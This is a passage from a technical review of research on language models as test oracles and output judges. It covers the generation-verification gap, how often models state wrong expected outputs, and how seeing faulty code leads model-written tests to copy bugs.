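| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Judging works clearly better than listing for models that can't reason, but the difference almost disappears for models that can. Chen and colleagues attribute this to reasoning letting a model go through the words one by one before it answers. This seems right, and it suggests that judging did better partly because it used 15 separate calls, while listing used one.

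They also had three of the smaller Qwen models write the rule as a Python function. The functions scored between 0.98 and 1.00, higher than the same models' judgements. The prompt stated the rule, so the models only had to translate it into code, and real specifications rarely state the rule so directly. Still, the problem with a single expected value does not apply to all written oracles.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on programs for 164 short Python problems. The judge read the problem and the program's code but no outputs, so this is not a test of output judges. For comparison, the same model wrote tests from the problem alone. With Qwen2.5-72B, the judge had an F1 of 0.90 and the tests 0.59. The tests accepted only 42% of correct programs and rejected 97% of incorrect ones, as one would expect from a mediocre predictor.

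The F1 score makes the judges look better than they are here, because a judge that accepted all 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect programs in the collection would score 0.78. The judges based on Qwen2.5-3B and 14B scored lower than that, at 0.76 and 0.74. The 7B and 72B versions scored above 0.78, so their advantage over the tests is more convincing.

Reasoning had mixed effects on a subset of 80 problems. Claude Opus 4.8's tests improved from 0.65 to 0.86, while its judgements scored 0.96. GPT-5.1's tests fell from 0.56 to 0.48, which could be due to chance, and its judgements rose from 0.87 to 0.92.

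Judging gets harder again when the output is a list that has to be complete. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, use the equation *x*³ − *x* = 0 as an example of a task whose wording already shows how to check an answer, by substituting it for *x*. Substitution checks each solution separately, so if a program should return all the solutions but returns only 0 and 1, both pass and the check doesn't reveal that −1 is missing.

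Chen and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.1 notices such gaps. They gave it lists of words that were supposed to satisfy a rule, along with all 15 candidate words. Some lists were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two valid words removed. GPT-5.1 caught the added words 94% of the time, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct lists. It found the missing words 64% of the time and proposed additions to 54% of the correct lists. Its detection rate was therefore 30 points above its false alarm rate for wrong words but only 9 points above for missing ones, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance. If a program must return all the pairs of numbers that add up to 15, a judge is probably more likely to notice a wrong pair than a missing one.

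### The generation-verification gap in language models

The generation-verification gap is the difference between a model's ability to produce answers and its ability to check them. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds: a factual gap between recalling a fact and recognising it, a computational gap between finding a solution and checking it, and an aesthetic gap between writing well and recognising good writing. Judging program outputs mostly involves the computational gap, although some specifications also rely on facts, such as the rules of the calendar.

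*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of the computational gap between checking an answer and producing one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route means looking up whether each step follows a line in the graph, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding a Hamiltonian cycle. Razin and colleagues trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to score a correct route above an incorrect one, and it ranked 99.3% of the pairs correctly on new graphs. When they had the same model write routes itself, it produced no correct ones.

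They also explain how this is possible. In their setup, the score of an answer *y* to a question *x* is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability before training, and β is a constant. The score depends on how much more likely the answer has become, not on how likely it is. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ/β is 2, this factor is about 7. A model that used to write a correct route one time in a billion could then be a perfect judge and still write one only about seven times in a billion.

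This shows that a language model can learn to check routes without learning to find them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary output judges, because the model was trained for this one task and only had to rank two routes, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the idea to reasoning in general. It describes solving a problem as finding a chain of deductions from the question to the answer, and checking as testing whether each deduction in a given chain holds. The argument is plausible for a worked solution, but a program's output normally comes without the steps that led to it, so the judge has no chain to test and may have to construct one.

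Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them, and with enough training most could do both. When the training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern on real data. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could neither state nor verify lottery numbers from years with little coverage, but they could do both for well-covered facts, such as recent stock index prices. The gap between stating and verifying appeared for facts with moderate coverage, and more reasoning didn't close it. More reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, which would cause an output judge to miss more bugs.

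Davidson and colleagues also replaced an invented fact with a new version and continued the training. The models then stated only the new version but confirmed both. This could be a problem for specifications that depend on changing facts, such as tax rates. If something similar holds for those, a judge might accept the output of a program that still uses last year's rate, even though the same model would have stated this year's rate when asked.

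Some evidence seems to show that judging is harder. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports a "remarkable mismatch" between how well the leading models of the time solved problems and how poorly they verified solutions without special prompting. It also finds that models could verify accurately when directed to, and suggests that ordinary training methods would fix the problem. These models are almost two years old, so the result is better evidence that judging needs to be learned or prompted than that today's models are bad at it.

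*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) is a weaker counterexample than its subtitle, "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand", suggests. Models of the GPT-4 generation often outperformed humans at producing text and images, but did worse than humans at choosing between candidates and answering questions about the results. These comparisons are with humans, so judging could still be the easier task for a model that is better than people at producing and worse at judging.

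A failed experiment by Chen and colleagues gives more reason to doubt output judges. For each definition, a model wrote ten lists of matching words. The same model then judged every listed word, and the researchers kept the ones it accepted. If models judge words better than they list them, the accepted words should have been clearly better than a single list, but they weren't at any of the four model sizes. (One table caption says that this experiment used the letter-pattern rules, but the scores only make sense for the word meanings.) This was partly because even ten lists left out about half of the valid words, and partly because the judge did barely better than chance on the model's own suggestions, although it had done well on wrong words that the researchers had chosen.

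Whether judging is easy therefore depends on where the wrong answers come from. Davidson and colleagues make the same point with the example of naming the capital of France, where "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London". A program that fails on a rare edge case tends to produce a wrong answer more like "London", with the right type, about the right size, and correct in most respects. If a model similar to the judge wrote the program, both models may also have misunderstood the specification in the same way.

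There is some evidence that the two abilities develop together. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to produce answers with models trained only to judge their own answers. Across three models and six benchmarks, those trained to judge solved problems about as well as the others, with much shorter reasoning. Practice at judging evidently improved their problem-solving, though it did not help Pythia-1B with Hamiltonian cycles. The results may differ because checking a mathematical answer often means solving the problem again, while checking a Hamiltonian cycle doesn't.

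Chen and colleagues discuss a study by Konstantinou and colleagues in which models were better at writing test oracles than at classifying existing ones as correct or incorrect. They consider this finding compatible with their own results, because writing one assertion is much easier than covering every valid answer, and because the models in that study judged an oracle's code, not a candidate solution. Neither study had a model judge the output of a program that had been run.

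## How often do models state the wrong expected output?

Published figures for how often a model states the right output, given only the specification and an input, range from almost 0% to about 80%. Much of this range comes from differences between models and between types of program. Most of the figures are for models that are old, small or running without reasoning, so they are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

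### A test writer that rejected nearly every program

Bouras, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *HoarePrompt*, got one of the worst results. They built CoCoClaNeL, a collection of 645 solutions to Codeforces problems from the first half of 2024, of which 322 are incorrect. Tambon and Papadakis later tested TRAILS on the same collection. For the incorrect solutions, Bouras and colleagues chose submissions that came right before a correct one, so the bugs tend to be subtle.

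HoarePrompt itself judges code without running it. A model works through the program and notes in ordinary language what must be true at each point, for example that a list is not empty. For a loop, it describes three iterations and generalises from them. The model then reads the problem statement and the annotated code, and decides whether the program is correct.

For comparison, Bouras and colleagues built a baseline called Tester, in which the model reads only the problem statement and writes tests with expected outputs. A computer runs the program on the tests, and Tester accepts the program only if it passes all of them.

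| Model | Tests per program | Tests passed | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8 | 10.0 | 5.1% | 1.2% | 0.109 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 17.3 | 7.9 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 0.096 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.5 | 6.5 | 5.2% | 0.7% | 0.131 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.7 | 5.0 | 10.9% | 5.5% | 0.099 |

On average, Tester accepted only 6.7% of the correct programs and rejected the rest. It also rejected nearly all the incorrect ones, so a rejection is almost no evidence that a program is wrong. About half of the programs in the collection are correct, as are about 49% of those Tester rejected. The Qwen model with 72 billion parameters accepted about as few correct programs as the one with 7 billion.

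A single wrong expected output is enough to reject a correct program, so the share of expected outputs that were wrong may be lower than 93%. The share of tests passed is better evidence. The average program passed between 36% and 45% of its tests, depending on the model. Incorrect programs lower this average, since they should fail some tests. But most of them were one submission away from being correct, and they probably return the right output on many of the small inputs that a model would think of. From the table, I think roughly half of the tests or more were wrong.

 

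Some of those tests were probably wrong for reasons other than the expected output. Between 15% and 25% of the programs failed every test, which suggests that the model sometimes got something basic wrong, such as the format of the input.

HoarePrompt's MCC was between 0.16 and 0.26, about twice Tester's on average, but it used about 41 times as many tokens. With three of the four models, even just asking whether the code was correct scored higher than Tester.

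### Why the tests rejected correct programs

Bouras and colleagues went through Tester's false alarms by hand and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of false alarms |
| --- | --- |
| The model described the logic correctly but calculated the wrong output | 58% |
| The problem has several valid answers and the test expected one of them | 21% |
| The model misread how the output depends on the input | 19% |
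| The tests didn't cover corner cases | 2% |

(The last category is puzzling. A missing test can let a bug through, but it can't cause the rejection of a correct program.)

An output judge would help with the 21%, because it can accept any valid answer. It would probably not help much with the 19%, since a model that misreads the problem statement when writing a test is likely to misread it when judging an output too.

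The 58% supports judging only if the judge can check the output without redoing the calculation that Tester got wrong. Contest problems often ask for a single number, such as a count or a minimum cost, and the judge may have to redo the calculation to check it. The audit is therefore weaker support for judging than the 58% might suggest.

### Wrong tests as feedback for repairing code

A test suite can be useful even if some of its expected outputs are wrong. Bouras and colleagues had two models write programs for 100 CoCoClaNeL problems, leaving out problems with several valid outputs. In the baseline, the model wrote one program and didn't revise it. In the second condition, it revised the program using failures on model-written tests, and in the third, it used HoarePrompt's verdicts.

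| Feedback | Problems solved, Llama 3.1 70B | Problems solved, GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 37% |
| Model-written tests | 29% | 42% |
| HoarePrompt | 33% | 47% |

With feedback from the tests, Llama 3.1 solved one fewer problem and GPT-4.1 solved five more. The average share of hidden tests passed also fell for Llama 3.1, from 56.3% to 54.9%, and rose for GPT-4.1, from 62.0% to 69.5%. Llama 3.1's drop of one problem in 100 could easily be chance, but Bouras and colleagues found cases where a wrong expected output led it to make a program worse.

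Bouras and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more from test feedback. That seems likely, but the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1's expected outputs were mostly right. GPT-4.1 could also revise its programs, which the baseline didn't allow, and one correct test may be enough to expose a bug. They didn't run GPT-4.1 as Tester on the 645 solutions, so its false alarm rate there is unknown.

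### A share of errors is not an error rate

Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, had GPT-4.1-nano write complete tests from the descriptions in seven collections of programming problems. They then checked whether the error in each faulty test was in the input or the expected output. It was in the expected output in about 80% to 100% of cases.

The 80% is a share of the errors, not of all the expected outputs. If a model writes 1,000 tests and ten are faulty, nine of them because of the expected output, then wrong outputs account for 90% of the errors but fewer than 1% of all the expected outputs.

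Huang and colleagues measured the actual accuracy in a separate experiment. They fixed 20 inputs per problem, had each model state the expected outputs from the description, and checked these against the benchmark's solution. The table shows both kinds of figure.

| Collection | Share of faulty tests due to the output, GPT-4.1-nano | Stated outputs that were right, GPT-4.1-nano | Stated outputs that were right, GPT-4.1-mini |
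| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 88.9% | 72.4% | 79.9% |
| MBPP | 84.6% | 69.3% | 78.1% |
| HumanEval-Pro | 91.4% | 52.5% | 63.1% |
| MBPP-Pro | 82.9% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| TestEval | 100% | 41.5% | 55.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 79.7% | 31.1% | 45.5% |
| ULT | 90.6% | 14.0% | 19.5% |

(Huang and colleagues leave the output share for TestEval blank, but they list no input errors, so it must be 100%.)

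Wrong expected outputs account for almost the same share of test errors on HumanEval (89%) and ULT (91%). Yet GPT-4.1-nano got 28% of its expected outputs wrong on HumanEval and 86% on ULT. The share is therefore useful for deciding where to look for mistakes in a test, but not for estimating how many there will be.

One weakness of the accuracy figures is that GPT-4.1-nano also wrote the 20 inputs. Some of these may be invalid, and an invalid input has no correct expected output.

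The errors also cluster by problem. GPT-4.1-mini got all 20 outputs right for 27% of the HumanEval problems. At 80% accuracy, it would have done so for only about 1% of problems if its errors had been random. So the model seems to handle some problems reliably and get others wrong repeatedly, perhaps because it misunderstood them. On LiveCodeBench, it got all 20 right for only 5% of problems.

These scores are for expected outputs that a model states directly. Nexus improves on them by having several model agents discuss each output and by running the tests against a model-written program.

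### Checking stated outputs against several accepted programs

A single reference solution is a risky standard, because it may return something even for an input that the problem doesn't allow. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) therefore used at least three programs per problem, all accepted by a contest site. They counted an input only if all the programs ran on it and returned the same output. They also restricted the study to problems with exactly one right output for each input, so a test could not be wrong for expecting one of several valid answers.

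The models read the problem statement and up to three examples, then wrote up to three tests. On 114 problems that Liang and colleagues set aside for evaluation, the expected output matched the accepted programs' output 28% of the time for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 50% for Qwen3.5-9B. On 142 problems they used while developing the method, the figures were 44% and 59%.

Complete sets of correct tests were much rarer, at 2.5% and 5.1% of attempts on the 114 problems, partly because of invalid inputs. For 21 of the problems, Qwen3.5-9B produced no usable input in three runs. Wrong outputs caused most of the faulty tests in Nexus, but bad inputs can also be a serious problem, at least for small models on contest problems.

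Two doctoral students in software engineering reviewed 300 inputs on which the accepted programs had failed or disagreed. After weighting the sample, they jointly judged 94% of these inputs invalid and 4% valid. Requiring the programs to agree therefore removes mostly invalid inputs, but also a few valid ones that may be unusually difficult.

Both models are small, and Liang and colleagues switched off reasoning in Qwen3.5-9B. But larger models also make many errors. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) report that 54% to 73% of the tests that the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder wrote for 161 handmade Python problems were valid. For the much smaller Gemma 3 on BigCodeBench, whose problems require calls to many software libraries, the range was 35% to 51%. A test can be invalid for reasons other than a wrong expected output, so these figures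 understate how often the models got the output right.

Training can make a model's tests much more accurate. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learn to write programs and tests together. The training raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model's tests by 46 percentage points on LiveCodeBench. Across three models and five benchmarks, the gains ranged from 7 to 62 points. A small model's low accuracy may therefore reflect too little training on this task more than a fixed limit.

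### Oracles from business requirements

Contest problems describe the expected behaviour precisely, unlike most people who commission software. Ma and Eistv (2026) tried vaguer specifications in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*. They took ten real bugs from Lang, a Java library, and compared the code before and after each fix. They then described the correct behaviour as a business requirement in non-technical language, deliberately leaving some ambiguity.

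Five models read the requirement and the method's signature, but no code or examples. They didn't state outputs for particular inputs. Each wrote Java code to serve as the oracle, so a computer did the calculating, and the remaining errors should come mostly from misreading the requirement or writing faulty code. Ma and Eistv compared the results with an oracle that they had written themselves and with the actual program:

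| Model | Agreement with the human-written oracle | Agreement with the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 64.4% |

(The Mistral figures cover nine bugs, because one of its oracles didn't compile.)

People who had seen the fix wrote an oracle that agreed with the program only 95.8% of the time, so some of the models' disagreement with the program comes from the requirements or the program itself.

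Results varied widely between bugs. All five models were perfect on one about time zones. No model's F1 score against the program exceeded 0.55 on another, where the program had to choose a number type based on how many digits the number had. Scores on a bug about whitespace were only 0.40 to 0.85, although ChatGPT had rated its requirement the clearest and least technical of the ten.

Ma and Eistv found no clear relationship between a model's accuracy and how technical or ambiguous the requirement was, but with ten bugs they could have detected only a very strong relationship. They describe the study as a pilot. The library is public, so the models may have learned some of the correct behaviour in training.

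### What newer models can do

LiveCodeBench tests this ability directly by giving a model a problem statement and an input and asking for the output. *DuET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on 442 problems from May 2023 to April 2024. Llama 3 8B got 27.2% right, Claude 3 Opus 57.8%, GPT-4 Turbo 67.5% and GPT-4o 73.5%, though GPT-4o may have seen some of the problems in training. In Han and colleagues' own runs, GPT-4 Turbo scored 65.8% with a single answer and 74.2% when they took the most common of ten answers.

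These models date from 2024. Han and colleagues note that the benchmark's setup for this task doesn't yet support newer ones, and there seems to be no published score for a 2026 frontier model. Scores for writing programs are easier to find. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) ranking on 1 September with 90.5%. But writing a program that calculates an answer is a different task from stating the answer.

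The best recent evidence comes from a related task, in which the model predicts a program's output from its code. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) covers 400 cases, most of them from difficult contest problems. Each program has one input that leads to a short run and one that leads to a longer run. The models could not run code or use other tools.

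| Model | Short run, reasoning on | Long run, reasoning on | Short run, reasoning off | Long run, reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 46.2% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 19.2% | 14.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 12.2% | 13.0% |

(For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means the lowest reasoning setting.)

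In one case, the program reads a string of zeros and ones and loops once per character. The correct output is 9 for a five-character input and 251,502 for a 1,002-character input. A person could work out the short case on paper but would probably make a mistake in the long one.

Reasoning doubles GPT-5.6 Sol's score on short runs and raises Qwen3.8-27B's almost sevenfold, so Qwen3.5-9B may score far higher with reasoning than the 50% that Liang and colleagues measured without it.

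Even with reasoning, the models rarely predicted the final output of a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in at most 6 of 60 attempts, and no other model got any right. This is only one routine, but it suggests that scores on contest programs may not predict performance on library code.

Earlier findings that models can't reliably calculate the output of a short program are thus out of date, at least for reasoning models. *TREAT* (2025) reported a perfect score for GPT-5 on predicting the outputs of Java programs from their code. But some high scores may partly reflect familiarity with the test questions. According to *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), models score near the maximum on the original examples of a popular output-prediction test but do much worse on the same programs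 with altered inputs.

This progress mainly concerns miscalculation, the largest category in the audit of Tester. Current models do best on short inputs, so a test writer can also keep inputs short, although some bugs appear only on long ones. Predicting outputs from code doesn't require understanding a specification, so the scores don't show whether models misread specifications less often. Better calculation also doesn't help with problems that have several valid answers.

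Tester rejected 93% of correct programs, and causes other than miscalculation accounted for 42% of the audited false alarms. As a rough estimate, a new model that never miscalculated but was otherwise the same would still reject about 39% of correct programs. The figure could be higher, because a program that failed one test through a miscalculation may also have failed another for a different reason. It could also be much lower, since newer models presumably read problem statements better.

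Nobody seems to have used a current reasoning model to rerun Tester on CoCoClaNeL or repeat Nexus's breakdown of errors. The closest thing to a retest is Chen and colleagues' comparison on short Python problems, where reasoning improved Claude Opus 4.8's tests but not GPT-5.1's. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), which covers five models and four benchmarks, reports that tests caught more faults when the oracles were written from an ordinary-language specification. It still concludes that people need to check the oracles.

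## What goes wrong when models write oracles with the code in view?

Most of the models in the previous section wrote tests from a problem statement alone. Real projects often have no such statement, and their tests have to call the project's own classes and methods, so test-writing tools usually show the model some of the code. This can go wrong in two ways.

The model may see too little of the code. It then calls methods that don't exist, so the test doesn't compile, or it checks something that the test isn't about. Or the model may treat the code as correct and record what the program does instead of what it should do. This function has three lines and one bug:

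```python
def shipping_cost(total):
    """Orders of 50 euros or more ship free. Others cost 5 euros."""
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5
```

The last line should have `>=` instead of `>`. A model that uses this line to work out the cost for an order of exactly 50 euros would write

```python
assert shipping_cost(50) == 5
```

whereas the docstring implies that the result should be 0. Like the one copied from the faulty `isLeapYear`, this assertion passes now and fails once somebody fixes the bug, which can make the fix look like a mistake.

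Showing the model more code should help with the first problem, but it could make the second one worse.

### Assertions that don't compile or check the wrong thing

In *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues collected 13,866 assertions that developers had added to 135 open-source Java projects after 1 September 2024, so that the models could not have seen them in training. They deleted each assertion and had ten open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, write a replacement. The models saw the test up to that point and the source code of the methods the test calls.

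A model's assertion counted as a match if its text contained the developers' assertion or was contained in it. The two best models, both with 32 billion parameters, matched the developers about 29% of the time, and the smallest ones about 3%. The models may have been right more often, because a correct assertion in different words counted as a miss.

Adding the rest of the test class and of the class under test hardly changed the results. Qwen2.5-32B's result, for example, rose from 28.5% to 29.7%. Molinelli and colleagues conclude that the extra code isn't worth including, although the same model's exact matches rose from 21% to 27%.

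In a smaller experiment on four of the projects, they planted faults in the code and measured how many the tests caught. They compared Qwen2.5-32B's assertions with the developers' own:

| Project | No assertions | Model's assertions | Developers' assertions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| twilio-java | 3% | 15% | 25% |
| liqp | 7% | 38% | 42% |
| nfe | 45% | 79% | 61% |
| ladybug | 19% | 41% | 52% |

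The averages, 43% for the model and 45% for the developers, are close only because of one project, nfe, which supplied 60 of the model's 79 assertions. In the other three, the developers' assertions caught more faults.

The comparison also leaves out the model's failures. Of its 79 assertions, 32 didn't compile, 8 failed when run, and 39 passed. The researchers kept only the 39 that passed, because the tool that plants the faults needs tests that already pass. They also manually checked the 47 assertions that compiled, and found that the 8 that failed were all wrong and the rest were correct.

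Planted faults can't reveal whether the model copied an assertion from the code, either. The tool plants them after the model has written the assertion, so one that records the program's current behaviour can catch them just as well as one based on the requirements. For example, `assert shipping_cost(50) == 5` would get credit for catching a planted fault that changed the 5 in the function to a 6.

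Molinelli (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Test Oracle Generation*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, tackles the compilation failures. It presents TRACTO, a system in which the model builds an assertion one word or symbol at a time. At each step, a Java parser lists what can legally come next, another program lists the names that exist in the project, and the model has to choose from these lists. It writes numbers and strings freely. The thesis compares three approaches on 3,448 assertions that developers wrote after the models' training data ended:

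| Approach | Accuracy | Compiled | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B without extra training | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B trained for the task | 33% | 73% | 51% |
| TRACTO, using the same 3B model and training data | 20% | 80% | 59% |

TRACTO stops generating an assertion that seems to be going wrong, and its last two figures cover only the assertions it finished. This may be why it is less accurate overall even though its assertions compile more often.

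The untrained model's 10% compilation rate is far below the 47 out of 79 for a sibling model in the four-project experiment, so such rates evidently depend a lot on the projects and the set-up. But a model a tenth of the size did much better after training for the task, which suggests that compilation failures are fixable. The "passed" column is a weaker measure of whether the assertions are right, because an assertion that copies a bug also passes.

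TOGLL, a 2024 system by Hossain and Dwyer, used language models to write assertions for inputs from the test generator EvoSuite. It compared six levels of context to study how much code to show the model. It is now mainly of historical interest because, as Molinelli and colleagues point out, its models predate ChatGPT and the bugs used to evaluate it came from a collection that had been public since 2014.

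In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) used 36 recent bugs from open-source Java projects, each with a test that exposes it. They deleted the assertions from each test and had a model write new ones, without telling it that the code was faulty. The model succeeded if the new test failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. They used StarCoder and GPT-4o mini, both now long out of date.

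| The model sees | Compiled | Succeeded | Succeeded, among those that compiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test only | 49% | 41% | 83% |
| Test and buggy method | 59% | 40% | 68% |
| Test and whole buggy class | 76% | 54% | 70% |

Giving the model the whole class helped because many more assertions compiled. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o mini succeeded 22% of the time when it saw only the test and 73% when it also saw the class. StarCoder's success rate, however, fell from 67% to 55%.

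This seems to contradict Molinelli and colleagues, who found that the rest of the class hardly mattered. But their shortest prompt already included every method the test calls, and they mostly compared the text of assertions instead of running them.

The success rate in the last column falls once the model sees the buggy code, but copying the bug explains little of the fall. An assertion that copies the bug passes on the buggy version and fails on the fixed one. The paper's figures imply that this happened in 0.1% of runs with the test only, 2.7% with the method and 0.9% with the class. Far more often (17% of runs with the class), the test failed on both versions, so at least one of its assertions was wrong whether or not the bug was there.

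Copying was probably rare because developers had written these tests to expose the bugs, and the steps before the assertion hint at what to check. One of the bugs is in jsoup, a library for handling web pages. A code comment describes a "deep copy" of a list of permitted tags and attributes, but the copy still shares data with the original. The test copies a list and then adds an attribute to the original. Even someone who has read the faulty code can guess that the next line should check that the copy hasn't changed.

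### Tests written from faulty code

A model that writes the whole test gets no such hint. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had eleven models write tests for 470 programming problems from three collections. The models saw a description of the task, a correct program, a faulty program, or the description with one of the programs. In the table, a test is right if the correct program passes it, and "bugs caught" is the share of faulty programs that the right tests caught. Both figures are averages over the three collections.

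| The model sees | Right tests | Bugs caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description | 72% | 69% |
| Description and correct program | 74% | 78% |
| Description and faulty program | 47% | 63% |
| Correct program | 62% | 64% |
| Faulty program | 47% | 42% |

Adding a correct program to the description raises the share of correct tests by less than 2 percentage points, while adding a faulty one lowers it by 25. So showing the model the code makes its tests more accurate on average only if fewer than about 1 in 18 programs are faulty.

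Showing the model the faulty program lowers the share of bugs caught much less, from 69% to 63%, because one correct test can be enough to catch a bug. The many wrong tests would still raise false alarms on a correct program.

Huang and colleagues also measured copying more directly, by checking how often tests passed on the faulty program. The rate was 35% for tests written from that program alone and 26% for tests written from the correct one. This 9-point rise is smaller than the 15-point fall in the share of correct tests, from 62% to 47%, so some of the additional incorrect tests probably fit neither program. The models were also less easily misled by their own code. The share of correct tests was lower with a faulty program than with a correct one, by about 17 points when the code came from elsewhere and 9 when the model had written it.

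The study's evidence from real projects is thin. It started with 993 tasks from Python projects, but for most of them the models wrote no correct tests from either the correct or the faulty code. On the 41 tasks it kept, the tests caught 13.5% of the bugs when the models saw the correct code and 7.1% when they saw the faulty code.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) used five models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. (An earlier study led by Konstantinou had found that faulty code biases individual assertions.) Each model first wrote ten programs for each task in three collections of Python problems. The researchers discarded the programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests. For each task, they then picked the faulty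 program that failed the fewest tests, so the bugs were fairly hard to find.

Tests that models wrote from the description in a fresh conversation caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when they wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty program. The drop ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1 mini.

Putting the faulty program next to the description in a fresh conversation had a similar effect. Once the program was there, removing the description lowered detection by only another 2 points, so these models seem to have relied mostly on the code. (In the older study, the description helped much more: with it, the tests caught 63% of the bugs instead of 42%.)

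Seeing the code lowered detection even when the models reasoned. With prompts to reason step by step, or to check their tests afterwards, detection was still about 13 points below the plain prompt without code. With built-in reasoning switched on, GPT-5 mini lost 13 points when it saw the code, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 9.

Even when the model wasn't shown the code, its tests missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had picked hard ones. The same model had also written the faulty program from the same description, and may have misread the description both times.

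Seeing the code seems to help a model choose test inputs but make it worse at predicting the correct outputs. Tests written from the description alone were often the least likely to trigger the fault, that is, to use an input for which the faulty program and the reference program give different outputs. They still caught the most faults, probably because their expected outputs were more accurate.

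### What happens to a copied bug later

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) cites this fall from 25% to 14% and examines what happens to copied bugs as a project develops. Regression tests protect existing behaviour against later changes, so tools that write them usually assume the current code is right.

The researchers took 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They planted small faults in the code around each change and kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but a model-written test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them. The model had up to six turns to write a test that covered the changed lines and passed.

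| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reveals the fault (fails on faulty code, passes on correct code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Copies the fault (passes on faulty code, fails on correct code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reverses a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raises an error. The generated test asserts that this call raises an error. Between 37% and 57% of tests that copy a fault assert an error in this way.

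Tests copied the fault 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as they revealed it, partly because of the procedure. The model had to keep revising each test until it passed, and a test that passes on the faulty code can't reveal the fault. The few tests that did reveal a fault were still failing after the last turn, and an ordinary tool would have discarded them. The model might have revealed more faults if it had been allowed to keep a failing test.

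Charoosaei and colleagues then followed 2,480 copied faults through as many as 49 later pull requests, putting the fault back into each new version of the code. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed despite the fault. Most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code, and only seven, all in pandas, began to detect the fault. Nobody in the simulation corrects the fault or the test, so the high pass rate mostly reflects how rarely developers rewrite a given piece of code.

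The projects' own tests later caught 36% of the copied faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. A project therefore can't count on its other tests to catch a copied fault.

The researchers used artificial faults and found that many of those the model revealed were obvious and unrealistic. They used only one fairly small model. They recommend that developers check expected values against the specification or the description of the change, and that tools report a failing test as a possible bug instead of repairing or discarding the test.

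### Should an output judge see the code?

These studies give some reason to hide the code from an output judge, though none of them compares a judge that sees the code with one that doesn't. A judge has to decide what the right output would be, or at least what it can't be, and faulty code seems to mislead models when they make that decision. In the coin-game example, the model followed the code and arrived at the wrong winner.

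A judge also needs the code less than a test writer does. In the study by Bodicoat and colleagues, seeing the whole class helped the model because more of its assertions compiled. A judge writes no assertions, so it doesn't need to know what a method is called or what type of object it returns.

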